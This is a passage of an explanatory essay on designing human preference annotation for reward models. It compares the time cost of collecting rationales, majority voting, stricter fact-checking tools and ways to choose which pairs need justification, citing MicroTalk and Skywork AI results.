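Drapeau and colleagues found the 7-point rise, but the 10-point rise is only an assumption. Under these conditions, asking for a rationale is worthwhile even if nobody reads it, provided it raises accuracy from 70% to at least 74.5%. If it has no effect on the choice, the text has to be at least as useful as the 50 comparisons that the developer gave up.

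Having three annotators compare each pair is a poor use of time here, though taking a majority vote also discards information about how divided they were. A developer who trained on the individual votes would keep more of that information and learn which pairs people disagree about. This is more useful for matters of taste, where the developer wants to know what share of people prefer each response.

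The calculation also assumes that annotators make independent mistakes. Drapeau and colleagues chose sentences on which earlier workers' labels had differed most from the correct ones. Accuracy from simple voting levelled off after three or four workers and never rose above 65%. For the same money, their full method reached 84%, but only with workers selected for the complexity of their justifications. More votes won't correct a misconception that many annotators share, but a good argument or a reliable reference might.

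The evidence for better checking comes from Skywork AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues asked the same annotators to check three similar sets of preference pairs with different amounts of help. They then measured how much each set improved a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

| What the annotators could use | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
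| Also notes from a language model on the task and the qualities a user would want | 72.1 |
| Also a strict checking procedure, search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Before the annotators checked the sets, reward models trained on them had differed by up to 0.6 points. The notes therefore had little clear effect, but the 2.1-point gain from the tools and procedure is too large to attribute to differences between the sets. The procedure required a web search for factual claims and had a language model run any code to test it.

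This is better evidence than there is for most extra fields, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues report the gain per set of pairs and not how much longer the checks took, so the gain per hour is unknown. In the illustration above, doubling the time per pair to four minutes is worthwhile only if accuracy rises from 70% to more than 78%. Such a rise seems plausible for facts and code, where a search or a test can settle the question, but not for a choice between a playful answer and a formal one.

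### Which pairs to ask about

A developer doesn't have to ask for a rationale every time. With the same 300 minutes, these are the results of different plans:

| When to ask for a rationale | Comparisons | Rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 150 | 0 |
| On a random fifth of pairs | 136 | 27 |
| On close pairs, if they make up 30% | 130 | 39 |
| Every time | 100 | 100 |

A random sample is usually enough for an audit. If 24% of all rationales mention length, a sample of 27 would estimate that share only to within about 16 percentage points, but a sample of 2,000 from a project with 40,000 records would estimate it to within 2 points. Asking for a rationale on every record would improve that estimate very little. Training may not need a rationale for every record either, since Li and colleagues' method in *EnGRICH* worked with human critiques on only a fifth of its comparisons.

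Sampling might also preserve much of the effect on how carefully annotators choose. The website could show whether a pair needs a reason only after the annotator has chosen. Annotators would then have to be ready to defend every choice but would write only a fifth of the explanations. Nobody seems to have tested this for comparisons of AI responses, and it could fail if annotators decide that the chance of having to explain a choice is too low to worry about.

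It makes sense to ask for reasons on close pairs because they include both weak preferences and guesses, which a reason might help to tell apart. However, the developer shouldn't use the annotator's own strength grade to pick these pairs. If "slightly better" always leads to another minute of writing, annotators will learn to answer "better", which makes the strength field less reliable. Similarly, if only unsure annotators had to explain themselves, they would learn to report more confidence. A reward model's score gap is a safer way to select close pairs, since annotators can't see it. It will miss pairs where the model wrongly scores one response much higher than the other, so some of the sample should still be random.

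Finding disputed pairs requires at least two annotators per pair. If each is independently right 70% of the time, they will disagree on 42% of pairs. If a choice takes two minutes and a rationale takes one, 300 minutes of annotator time would cover about 62 pairs when both annotators explain their choices only on the 26 or so where they disagree. If both explained every choice, the same time would cover only 50 pairs.

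The first annotator has usually moved on by the time the second disagrees, and would have to reread the pair to justify their choice. Drapeau and colleagues faced the same problem in MicroTalk and asked the first worker to justify their answer to every question, so an argument is ready for the first worker who disagrees. When everyone agrees, this wastes only one justification per question, because MicroTalk needs just one argument for each answer. That makes sense when five or more people answer each question. In a preference dataset with two annotators per pair, the first annotator's justification would go unused on the 58% of pairs where the second agrees, so it would often be cheaper to ask only the annotator who disagrees for a justification and have a third person settle the dispute.
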